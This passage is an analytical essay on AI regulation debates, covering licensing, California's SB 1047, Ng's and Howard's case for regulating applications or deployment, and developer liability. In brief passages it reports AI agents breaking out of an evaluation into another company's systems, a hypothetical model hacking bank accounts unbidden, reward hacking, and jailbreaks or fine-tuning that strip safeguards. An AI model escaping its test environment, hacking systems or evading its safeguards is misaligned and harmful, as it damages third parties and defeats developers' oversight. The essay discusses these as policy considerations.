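These harms can arise without any licence. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that thousands of applications already ran on GPT-3.5, and Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million, which excludes most competitors even without a licence. The important question is how many more developers a licence would keep out. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and proposed subsidies for smaller organisations, outside expertise, and waiting periods before regulators could take jobs in the industry. The senators' framework included strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff.

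Those measures would do little to help developers of open-weight models. A small company can use a subsidy to pay for tests, but it cannot promise that people who download its model will leave the safeguards in place. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe. Howard concluded that developers of open frontier models could never give the same guarantees as developers of closed ones. If he was right, a strict licence would exclude open models however fairly the board treated applicants, and the replies to the argument about concentration are weakest on this point.

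### Outside scrutiny

Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan also drew on computer security to argue that systems become safer when many people can inspect them. They said a licence that confined the best models to a few companies would stop outsiders from finding faults. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, made a similar case, and LeCun, Ng and Narayanan were among its more than 1,800 signatories. It described openness as "an antidote, not a poison" and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

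The statement does not mention licences, and its signatories acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models, so it is weak evidence of what LeCun and Ng thought about a particular licensing scheme. Both did sign its concession that openly available models "come with risks and vulnerabilities" and that malicious people can abuse them.

A licence can also require outside scrutiny. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted independent researchers to have the data they needed to evaluate models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside testers to have enough resources and access, and to report their results publicly or to a regulator. Without a legal requirement, a company with a closed model can refuse all of this, so a licence with these conditions could increase scrutiny of closed models. It still would not let anyone with an idea examine the weights,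 because somebody would have to choose the testers. The objection is therefore weak against a licence that only adds inspections, though it remains strong against one that prevents open release.

### Whether SB 1047 was a licence in disguise

SB 1047 had no licensing board. Bengio and colleagues emphasised in their August letter that companies would not need a government agency's permission to train or deploy a model. They also wrote that the bill relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. Strict liability would make a developer pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

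The letter was accurate about government permission but less complete about self-assessment, because the June amendments had added the auditor's certificate, which in effect let a private auditor veto a release. The March text's ban on beginning risky training was also strict, but it left the judgement to the developer. The final text included neither the certificate nor the ban.

"Licence" is the wrong word for the final bill, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a developer was breaking the law, whereas an applicant for a licence has to persuade the authority that its product is safe. The remaining argument for calling the bill a disguised licence is that it was vague. A company that cannot tell what "reasonable care" requires, and that faces heavy damages if it guesses wrong, may delay a release until officials or auditors seem satisfied. The attorney general's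 power to ask a court to stop a violation would have given companies some reason to wait.

A cautious company might have preferred a licence in one respect, because an agency eventually approves or refuses an application. Under SB 1047, a developer could have released a model in good faith and learned only in court whether its precautions had been adequate. A critic could object to this uncertain liability without claiming that the bill required permission.

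### Prior approval in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of individual models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. In June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reported that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The framework was officially voluntary, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted doubts about whether companies could really decline. The administration had still not published it by October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

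Export law imposed a more literal licence requirement. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June. The order followed a report that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

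The shutdown suggests that governments can enforce licences for frontier models, at least when a company runs its model on machines it controls. The same order could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Howard's worry about a small group deciding who gets access also looks more concrete after that summer. De Mooy reported that a limited set of organisations received approved access under unpublished selection criteria. But officials did this without the kind of licensing board Howard had warned about. Rasser argued that the lack of an established process makes capture more likely, because unverified claims by private companies can then determine what the government does. He proposed a review agency created by statute, with safeguards against capture.

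Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier models undergo mandatory testing, as aircraft do, and that the government have formal power to block or reverse the release of those that fail (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The week before, two members of the House had released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would override state laws on model development for three years and have a federal centre write voluntary standards. De Mooy noted that the bill also included transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

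De Mooy accepted that security review before release was reasonable in principle, but objected to the secrecy. She pointed out that the US government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger a review under its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A published threshold for AI would at least let developers know whether they had to submit a model for review.

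## Regulating applications instead of general-purpose models

Andrew Ng doubts that anyone can judge how dangerous a model is before people build something with it, and reviewing models before release makes sense only if someone can. In a TIME essay published just after the Assembly passed SB 1047 in August 2024, he wrote that the bill made "the fundamental mistake of regulating a general purpose technology" when lawmakers should regulate applications. Supporters of SB 1047 thought its critics often misdescribed it, but a Brookings commentary on those misrepresentations treated this point as a genuine disagreement about how to regulate technology.

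### Ng's argument and the electric motor

Ng's case has four premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology with countless uses, and the beneficial uses vastly outnumber the harmful ones.
2. The benefit or harm almost always arises in a particular application.
3. The company that supplies the technology cannot determine what other people do with it, or guarantee that nobody will misuse it.
4. The law should place duties where harm arises, on people who are able to prevent it.

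He concluded that legislators should regulate applications, not the technology. His argument requires the last premise, though he only implies it in his essay.

Ng's main example is the electric motor. Manufacturers can put a motor in a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Ng thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. He added that computer and pencil makers likewise cannot promise that no customer will hack into a bank or write something illegal. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a June 2024 letter to his readers, he predicted that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

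Ng had already used the motor analogy in late 2023 to criticise thresholds based on computing power. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* for a US Senate forum on AI, he accepted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so he thought horsepower was a poor measure of risk, and model size no better. He preferred rules that became stricter as an application reached more people. He argued that a chatbot company with 100 million users creates much more risk than a research project with 100, and can more easily afford to comply. He also wanted large platforms to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists. This would be substantial regulation, but it would not apply to a developer who only trained a model, however capable the model was.

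The TIME essay gave two examples of good regulation. In July 2024 the US Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, a bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. In August the Federal Trade Commission acted against fake product reviews, including AI-generated ones. Both measures addressed harm that was already happening and that could be described without explaining how a model works. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported a similar comparison by Representative Zoe Lofgren, who wrote that California's other bills, on sexual deepfakes and AI in election advertising, had "a firmer evidentiary basis" than SB 1047.

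Ng told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". This combines two separate distinctions, one between hypothetical and concrete risks and the other between the technology and its applications. Applications can also carry hypothetical risks, and models can carry concrete ones, such as the theft of their weights. Good evidence for a risk is a reason to address it, but lawmakers still have to decide whether to regulate the model or its uses.

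### Howard on models and systems

Jeremy Howard argued for a similar division on more technical grounds. His essay *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), dated 17 June, distinguished a model from a system. A model consists of weights, which are a long list of numbers, and code that uses them in calculations. Howard printed the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, all tiny decimals such as 0.0005, and noted that the code to run the model takes fewer than 300 lines and mostly multiplies and adds. A system exists once somebody connects a model to inputs and lets its outputs affect something. ChatGPT, for example, was a system that ran on the model GPT-4o.

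Howard also distinguished between releasing a model and deploying it. Releasing a model means giving its weights and code to someone else, while deploying it means creating and running a system that uses it, whether for the public or only inside the company. He wanted the law to regulate deployment and not release. A company that deploys a system can test how it behaves in practice, monitor its inputs and outputs, and provide human oversight and appeals. A developer who has released weights can do none of this for other people's systems.

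The developer also cannot control how a model will behave after others train it further. Howard's example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang "a complete lie". Another developer fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the resulting model, Dolphin, described the camps and the number of people held there. Wiener had recently proposed that the original developer remain responsible for any version fine-tuned with less than 25 percent of the original computing, a threshold more than 800 times higher than the share used for Dolphin.

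From this Howard concluded, as he had about licences, that requiring developers to show that a large model was safe before release would prevent them from releasing one openly. He thought only open developers would suffer, because companies such as OpenAI deploy their best models without releasing the weights. But SB 1047 also required developers to complete its assessment before putting a closed chatbot into use.

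Howard also believed that the bill, as drafted in June, would cover almost no large models. It defined an AI model as something that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Developers spend more than 99 percent of a language model's training computation on the base model, which learns only to predict missing words. Howard thought a base model did not influence any environment and so fell outside the definition. Chatbots built from base models would fit it, but their extra training would use too little computation to reach the bill's threshold.

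A court would probably have rejected this reading. A base model generates text, text can influence what people and computers do, and the definition required only that the outputs "can" have an influence. Judges are also reluctant to interpret a law about very large models in a way that exempts nearly all of them. But Howard was right that the wording fitted systems better than models. In *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, published two days later, Howard (2024) reported that the Assembly's privacy committee had traced the wording for him to another bill, AB 2885. That bill was meant to give California a single definition of artificial intelligence, and its drafters had combined earlier definitions from the United States and abroad, all of which described a system.

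Howard took this as support for his proposal to replace "model" with "system" throughout SB 1047. It shows that someone borrowed the definition from a different context, but not that Wiener meant to regulate systems, since the bill's thresholds measured the computing power used in training and many of its duties applied before training began.

In the second essay, Howard also conceded that rules for systems would not stop people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, and would only prevent well-meaning people from causing it by accident. He presented the decision as a choice of values between keeping the largest models inside a few companies and letting many people have them, accepting that some of those people will be malicious. He did not claim that regulating deployment gives the same protection as regulating release. Much of SB 1047 was about malicious people, so his amendment would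 have removed a large part of the bill's purpose.

### Safety as a property of models

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng wrote that safety is "a property of applications" and credited the idea to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who had also argued against licensing. Their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, explains why a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email may only mention a close deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

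They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary laboratory biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped an attacker. A model that produced only true statements would not end disinformation either, because a propagandist could ask for accurate summaries and add the misleading context later. The essay cites research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information had 50 times the effect of false information on social media.

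Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The two researchers still saw a use for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, because it could warn defenders about what attackers would soon be able to do. They did not expect it to show whether people could misuse a model, since people can misuse any model.

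Their position was less sweeping than their title suggests. They wrote mainly about misuse, and thought the argument was weaker for accidents and for reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. They accepted that developers should train models to refuse to produce images of child sexual abuse, because such images are wrong however they are used. They also wanted everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Ng's rule would seem to exclude such a duty, because it would fall on companies that supply a general-purpose service.

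Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded much of this by listing exceptions. The important question for SB 1047 is whether those exceptions include the few catastrophic harms the bill covered.

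### Testing the premises

AI has countless uses, as Ng says, but it doesn't follow that the law should ignore the technology itself. His Senate statement compared AI with electricity, and governments regulate power stations and the grid as well as appliances. The claim that good uses vastly outnumber bad ones is also less decisive than it looks, because some uses matter far more than others, and a model that benefits millions of people can also help one person kill thousands.

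The premise that harm arises in applications holds best for motors. A motor contributes little to what makes a guided bomb dangerous, and a bomb-maker can easily find another one. A sufficiently capable model might contribute expertise that an attacker lacks, which is why it mattered under the bill whether the model had materially contributed to the harm. The horsepower comparison also misses the purpose of the bill's threshold. SB 1047 used the threshold of 10^26 training operations to determine which developers had to run tests, as a tax office might use income to decide whose returns to check. It did not treat every model above the threshold as dangerous.

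In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley accepted that autonomous weapons pose real risks but thought the bill's safeguards were overkill for "an AI designed to write poetry". His objection depends on developers building a separate model for poetry, but a company that spends $100 million on training usually wants a model that can do many things. The same model may write poems and answer questions about pathogens.

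*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* raises the most difficult question for Ng's approach: if a criminal with no respect for the law uses a model to inflict massive damage, "what is the 'application'?" Ng could answer that it is the attack or the weapon, and his June letter said that governments might ban certain munitions. But murder and biological weapons are already illegal, and another rule would add little because the attacker will not test the "application" for safety or file a report. The blender comparison works because blender manufacturers are easy to find, sell their products openly and want to stay in business.

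Ng's motor analogy, and his claim that suppliers cannot control how people use their technology, fit open-weight models much better than hosted ones. A motor maker usually cannot see how a motor is used after selling it, and a developer who publishes a model's weights is in much the same position. A company that runs a model on its own computers, however, receives every request. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that such a company can detect misuse far more easily by examining hundreds of queries from one account than by having the model judge each query, and that it can then suspend the account.

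Ng supported this premise partly with evidence that models are hard to protect from misuse. In June 2024 he noted that there was no known defence against people fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training, and that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also worked on closed models. But the same evidence could support more caution before release, particularly for open weights, which developers cannot recall. Ng's conclusion follows only if the misuse that safeguards miss is rare or mild enough to accept, or if someone downstream can stop it.

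In his essay, he also wrote as if being unable to guarantee safety meant being unable to do anything, although the bill required only reasonable care. Howard made a similar leap when he wrote that no one can "reasonably guarantee" the safety of a model outside a system.

Even if most harm arises downstream, it may be cheaper to prevent it upstream. Suppose building a safeguard into a model costs $20 million, and 1,000 companies would otherwise each have to spend $50,000 on a filter. The filters would cost $50 million in total, so the safeguard is cheaper as long as it works about as well. With fewer than 400 companies, the filters would be cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned the legal principle behind this comparison, the "least cost avoider", which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They also admitted that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the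 rest of society". For instance, because any image might now be fake, everybody has to learn new ways of checking what is real.

Their own warning about licensing, that a flaw in one model would affect thousands of applications, also supports having the developer repair the flaw in the model. Thousands of customers then do not each have to find it.

European lawmakers faced this question before California did. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from several of its requirements. The draft based its rules on a system's intended purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared applying those rules to models with no intended purpose to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". In April 2023, researchers led by the AI Now Institute and other organisations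 objected to the exemption, with more than 50 signatories. They wanted regulation "throughout the product cycle, not just at the application layer", as quoted in Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023). They were concerned that the original developers choose the training data and make the main design decisions, which a company building an application may be unable to inspect or change. This argument does not depend on expecting AI to cause a catastrophe.

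Safety engineers give Ng's argument some support, including on motors. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explained in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that their field normally assesses a product in its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can use against frail people, while in a factory the main precaution may be a way to disable it before maintenance. One of the three had advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor at each wheel or a single one on the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing an actual design. It was still possible, and the car industry has a standard that allows engineers to assess a part out of context. They had to do so because the same part could go into many different cars.

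McDermid and colleagues contrasted this with the safety frameworks of AI companies, which look for capabilities that would matter in many settings. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, covers a model's ability to automate cyberattacks, help people develop biological threats, speed up AI research, or gain resources to run more copies of itself. The York engineers compared such capabilities to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines together. They argued that, from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering, nobody can assess a capability's benefit or risk without knowing the context, and they hoped to connect the two approaches. A test can show that a model can find and exploit software flaws, but the resulting damage would depend on who has access to the model and how well potential victims have protected themselves.

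Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who supported the bill, replied to Ng by comparing AI to explosives. Explosives have peaceful uses, he wrote in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, but the law still regulates their manufacture, distribution, sale and reporting. This example disproves the general rule that governments should never control a dual-use technology at its source, but it does not show that AI is more like explosives than motors, because explosives have fewer uses and nobody can copy them for free. Governments tend to control a product at its source when its worst misuse is very serious and the product contributes a lot to that misuse. Whether frontier models meet that description is partly an empirical question, and the comparison with motors rests on the assumption that they do not.

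### Four cases under both approaches

The two approaches place duties on different people. The table applies Ng's and Howard's proposals to four cases and compares them with SB 1047.

| Case | Who would have duties under application-level rules | Who would have duties specific to the case under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot gives dangerous advice | The company that offers it to patients | Usually nobody, because harm to individual patients falls short of critical harm |
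| A service makes sexual deepfakes | The service's operator and its customers | Nobody, for the same reason |
| A terrorist asks a model for help with a biological weapon | The terrorist; for Howard, also any company running the model as a service | The developer, if the model is a covered model |
| An agent causes harm while its developer is testing it | Nobody, by Ng's definition of an application; the developer, by Howard's definition of deployment | The developer, if the model is a covered model |

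Application-level rules suit the medical chatbot best. Whether its advice is safe depends on who the patients are, what the company tells them and whether a doctor checks the answers. The company knows these things, but the model's developer generally does not. A health regulator can require evidence for a specific claim, such as that the chatbot recognises stroke symptoms, and can order the product off the market. Ng named medical devices as an area where he wanted good regulation.

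The boundary is less clear when a patient asks for medical advice from an ordinary chatbot not marketed for medicine. The chatbot could still count as an application with a large reach under Ng's scheme, and would count as a deployed system under Howard's. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded flawed medical advice from their argument. They thought it made sense to study the models themselves for this problem, because every application built on a model may inherit its high rate of wrong answers. Testing the model would therefore be useful here too, but the main duties belong to the company that serves patients.

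A deepfake service has an operator whom a victim or prosecutor can pursue, and a rule against such services applies whichever model they use. SB 1047 would not have helped the victim. Regulating applications works less well when someone downloads an image model and makes the pictures at home, because there is no service to close and the victim may never identify the person responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their thesis, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. A developer can therefore only block all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a worthwhile sacrifice, unlike refusing to write emails, and that developers could enforce the block in the model, at least for closed models. They also reported that open models substantially increased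 the risk of non-consensual intimate images, although they had found that the models of early 2024 added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Laws on use should be the main protection against deepfakes, supplemented by safeguards in the model.

Rules on AI applications offer the least protection against biological weapons. A terrorist building one is already breaking the law, and the model's developer may be the only company involved. If the developer runs the model as a service, Howard's deployment rules could require it to watch for suspicious requests, but his proposal would not restrict the release of the same model's weights. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had duties of testing, safeguards and security.

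Ng told the Senate that most of the biologists he had consulted thought making a bioweapon would remain very hard even with AI, just as winning an Olympic medal remains very hard even though ChatGPT can advise people on how to do it. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies, with far more resources, would begin producing many cheap new cures before terrorists could make new organisms. The argument is plausible for an attacker who needs to invent something, but less so for one who wants to make a known pathogen. It also concerns the models of 2023, while a law on frontier models has to deal with later ones.

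Other downstream controls can still help. Screening DNA orders, for example, would work even against attackers who don't use AI. But DNA companies also supply a general-purpose technology, mostly to customers with legitimate aims. Requiring them to screen orders controls a dual-use technology near its source, which is what Ng objected to for AI. Regulating models handles this case better than regulating AI applications does, but on its own it offers little protection once somebody has removed the safeguards from an open model.

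Ng's and Howard's positions differ on AI agents that are still being tested. In his Senate statement, Ng described an AI system that is in a company's data centre, "subject to testing and experimentation", and not yet available to any user. He classed it as technology, "essentially a piece of math", which becomes an application only when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose. If such a system escaped its test environment and damaged another company's computers, Ng's rules would not cover it, because there would be no application. This is a real possibility. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

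Howard's definition of deployment can cover an agent that is still in training. He wrote that a model is already deployed, and can cause harm, if its inputs and outputs are connected to outside systems during training. He also wrote that there was no safety reason to treat internal deployment differently from external deployment. His rules could therefore make the developer isolate the agent and monitor what it does. SB 1047 would have required the developer to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down from the start of training, but not yet to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. A well-written version of Howard's proposal might have been stricter than the bill in this case.

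The difference also matters if alignment is hard, because a model might then cause harm that nobody asked for, even before its developer has chosen a use for it. That would be a serious exception to Ng's premise that harm arises in applications. To keep his approach, he would have to judge the danger to be small or add a separate rule for laboratories. Howard's approach can cover the danger during testing, because it regulates what a developer connects a model to, even when the developer is the only user.

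## Developer liability and the burden on startups

Howard, Li and Ng all objected to making developers answer for what other people do with their models. Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission he sent to the bill's authors in April 2024, compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot stop every harmful use. If the law made the creators of such tools liable, he argued, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could create them. In her August essay for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that liability would force developers to "pull back and act defensively". Ng (2024), in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, added that many open-source teams have no revenue to pay for lawyers and auditors. Their argument has four premises:

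1. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee or prevent every harmful one.
2. SB 1047 would make the developer liable for harmful uses.
3. Developers who face liability for things they cannot control will hold models back or spend heavily on legal protection.
4. Only large companies can afford that protection.

The first premise is true, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the bill's supporters. The June text left the original developer responsible for versions of a model that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of all those versions. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures showing that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour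 after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one token for every 65 million in GPT-4's original training.

Ng argued that developers could not certify a model's dangers because "even leading AI researchers aren't sure what harms models might cause". This objection does not require alignment to be easy. Its premise becomes stronger the harder it is to predict how models behave, although unpredictability is also a reason to demand more care.

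### What negligence law already requires

Developers were already liable for carelessness. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that it failed to take that care and that this caused the injury. Courts consider expert opinion, earlier cases and the industry's safety practices. They usually reject claims for harm that the defendant could not have foreseen.

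A developer therefore has to consider only the dangers that a prudent company would expect. Li had implied that it would have to predict every use of a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that public warnings from AI experts and companies would help victims show that serious misuse was foreseeable. The same reasoning can apply to alignment failures. In one of their hypothetical cases, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The developer might be liable for failing to guard against this.

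The law is still uncertain. Few if any cases have involved general-purpose models, and van der Merwe and colleagues called foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and states could differ over AI in the same way.

Ng made the best argument from this uncertainty. He imagined a developer taking precautions that seem reasonable today, and a jury deciding years later, after views on AI have changed, that they were not. He described this as a prosecutor winning a conviction, but a dispute about reasonable care under SB 1047 would have been a civil case. Jurors in a negligence case are also supposed to consider what a prudent person would have done at the time, though they may find it hard to ignore a later disaster. This problem exists throughout negligence law, so developers of every size would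 face it even without SB 1047.

The objection would be much stronger against strict liability, which does not depend on fault. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) wanted strict liability for frontier models and thought the bill did not go far enough.

### What SB 1047 would have added

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than what developers already faced. Under existing law, any victim could sue over any model, while only the attorney general could sue under the bill. He added that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed.

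His second point was wrong about the final text, which let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. The bill also added its duties to existing law, so they could not have reduced a developer's total liability. They might have helped private plaintiffs too, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. The bill also let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.

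The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was right to tell Wiener that SB 1047 created new civil liability. It was less convincing about existing liability. It argued that contracts between developers and users already limit negligence claims, citing a California rule on purely financial losses. But a contract with a customer does not bind a stranger injured in an attack, and the bill mainly concerned deaths and physical or financial damage on a huge scale.

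The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. The objection was based on a reading of an optional exemption in the spring drafts, which the Assembly removed in June. Under the final standard of reasonable care, a disaster would not have proved that the developer was at fault.

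Liability may lead a developer to withhold a model even if its precautions are good, because it fears legal fees or a mistaken verdict. If releasing a model would earn its developer $50 million and bring other people benefits worth $500 million, but the developer expects to lose $60 million in court, it will not release the model. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* therefore went too far in arguing that liability can dissuade a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself thinks the risk of catastrophe is too high. How often careful developers would withhold models depends on how reliably courts can recognise them, which has not yet been tested with a frontier model.

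Liability can also deter too little. A startup with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes $500 million of damage or $5 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues cited this limit as one reason to supplement lawsuits with safety rules that apply before harm occurs. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

### A hypothetical attack on an electricity grid

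The academics' letter listed four conditions that must all be met before a developer owes damages under SB 1047. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, at a computing cost of $150 million. After its release, criminals get precise instructions from the model for shutting down an electricity grid, and their attack causes $600 million of damage.

| Condition in the letter | In this case | What would change the answer |
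|---|---|---|
| The model causes or materially enables mass casualties or $500 million of damage through a weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, an autonomous crime or something equally grave | Met | The attack causes only $60 million of damage |
| Training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million | Met | The company spent $80 million |
| A search engine, a weak AI model or public information could not have replaced the model | Met if the criminals had already failed with other tools | A public website gives the same instructions |
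| The developer failed to take reasonable care | Depends on what the company did | See below |

The attorney general would have a strong case if the company's own tests had shown that the model could plan such attacks and the company had released it with weaker safeguards than its competitors used. If the company had tested the model thoroughly and matched the best safeguards in the industry, but someone had bypassed them with a new trick, it would probably not have to pay, even though the damage would be the same.

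The letter's conditions were narrower than the bill's. Damage of $60 million would not have been a critical harm, but the final text allowed civil penalties for any violation that harmed people or property, with no minimum amount of damage. This company's penalty for a first violation could have reached $15 million, a tenth of its computing cost. The grid's owners could also have sued for negligence under existing law.

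### Who would have been covered

In the summer of 2024, the bill apparently covered no existing developer. The academics' letter described the computing threshold as "more than any model that exists today". Howard's estimate of about $100 million for GPT-4 suggests that at least one developer had already come close to the cost threshold, but a model had to pass both thresholds to be covered. His April submission called the definition of a covered model "extremely broad", and the bill's March text had no cost threshold.

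Andreessen Horowitz argued that the definition would soon include startups. It counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. However, the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google and Meta had trained their models from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26.

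The firm's figures are more useful for estimating when the first models would have crossed the threshold. It cited research by Epoch AI showing that the computing used for training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers who had reached 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. If the best models used a tenth of the threshold, as the committee estimated, it would take about 20 months. The first covered models would have appeared between mid-2025 and early 2026, and by October 2026 the bill would probably have applied to the leading laboratories. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described frontier developers as a "handful" of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Other companies with $100 million to spend on one model would have joined them as they caught up.

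Few of those would be startups in the ordinary sense. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. A company can spend that money on salaries, running its service and training several smaller models without ever training a covered one. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, cited the cost threshold as a guarantee that the bill would not hamper startups. He was right about the bill's direct duties, which would not have applied to Li's "budding coders and entrepreneurs".

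The worry that the thresholds would become outdated was more reasonable. Andreessen Horowitz recalled American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its speed and would now apply to a smartphone. SB 1047 guarded against this for new models by also setting a cost threshold, but it had no cost threshold for fine-tuning until August, and a state office could have changed the computing threshold from 2027. Ng warned that small teams might end up having to hire auditors. The committee replied that the office would have to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards. This requirement limited the office's discretion but did not give small teams a fixed exemption. The August amendments gave them one by setting a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million to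 reach, so the minimum would start to make a difference once computing prices had fallen by two thirds.

### Startups that build on other companies' models

Most AI startups use models that somebody else trained, so a law can affect them even if it exempts small developers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported fears that companies like Meta would stop publishing their models to reduce their liability. Andreessen Horowitz added that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the state had it shut down.

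A similar loss of access happened in June 2026, when federal export rules led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public for more than two weeks. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have needed a court order to force a shutdown, and a judge could have considered the effect on customers. This would have made a sudden loss of access less likely, but a startup that depended on one supplier would still have had reason to worry.

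The final text included one protection for these startups that the debate largely overlooked. It would have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to a model. A large developer could still have raised its prices to cover legal costs, but it could not have required a startup to pay the damages.

### Compliance costs and departures from California

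Howard listed fees, audits and legal counsel among the costs that would keep small companies out of the market, but gave no amounts. The committee, which did not show what compliance would cost either, replied that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because developers claimed they already carried out similar risk assessments. By August the amendments had also abolished the new state division whose fees had worried Howard and the R Street coalition.

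Using hypothetical figures, a developer with ten compliance staff at $300,000 each and a $2 million yearly audit would spend $5 million a year on compliance. That is 5 percent of the computing cost of a $100 million model and 0.5 percent for a $1 billion model. The critics were right that fixed costs fall hardest on the smallest companies that have to pay them, but the smallest company here could already spend $100 million on training, and an extra 5 percent would be unlikely to decide whether it survived. Unpredictable damages could matter more to its investors.

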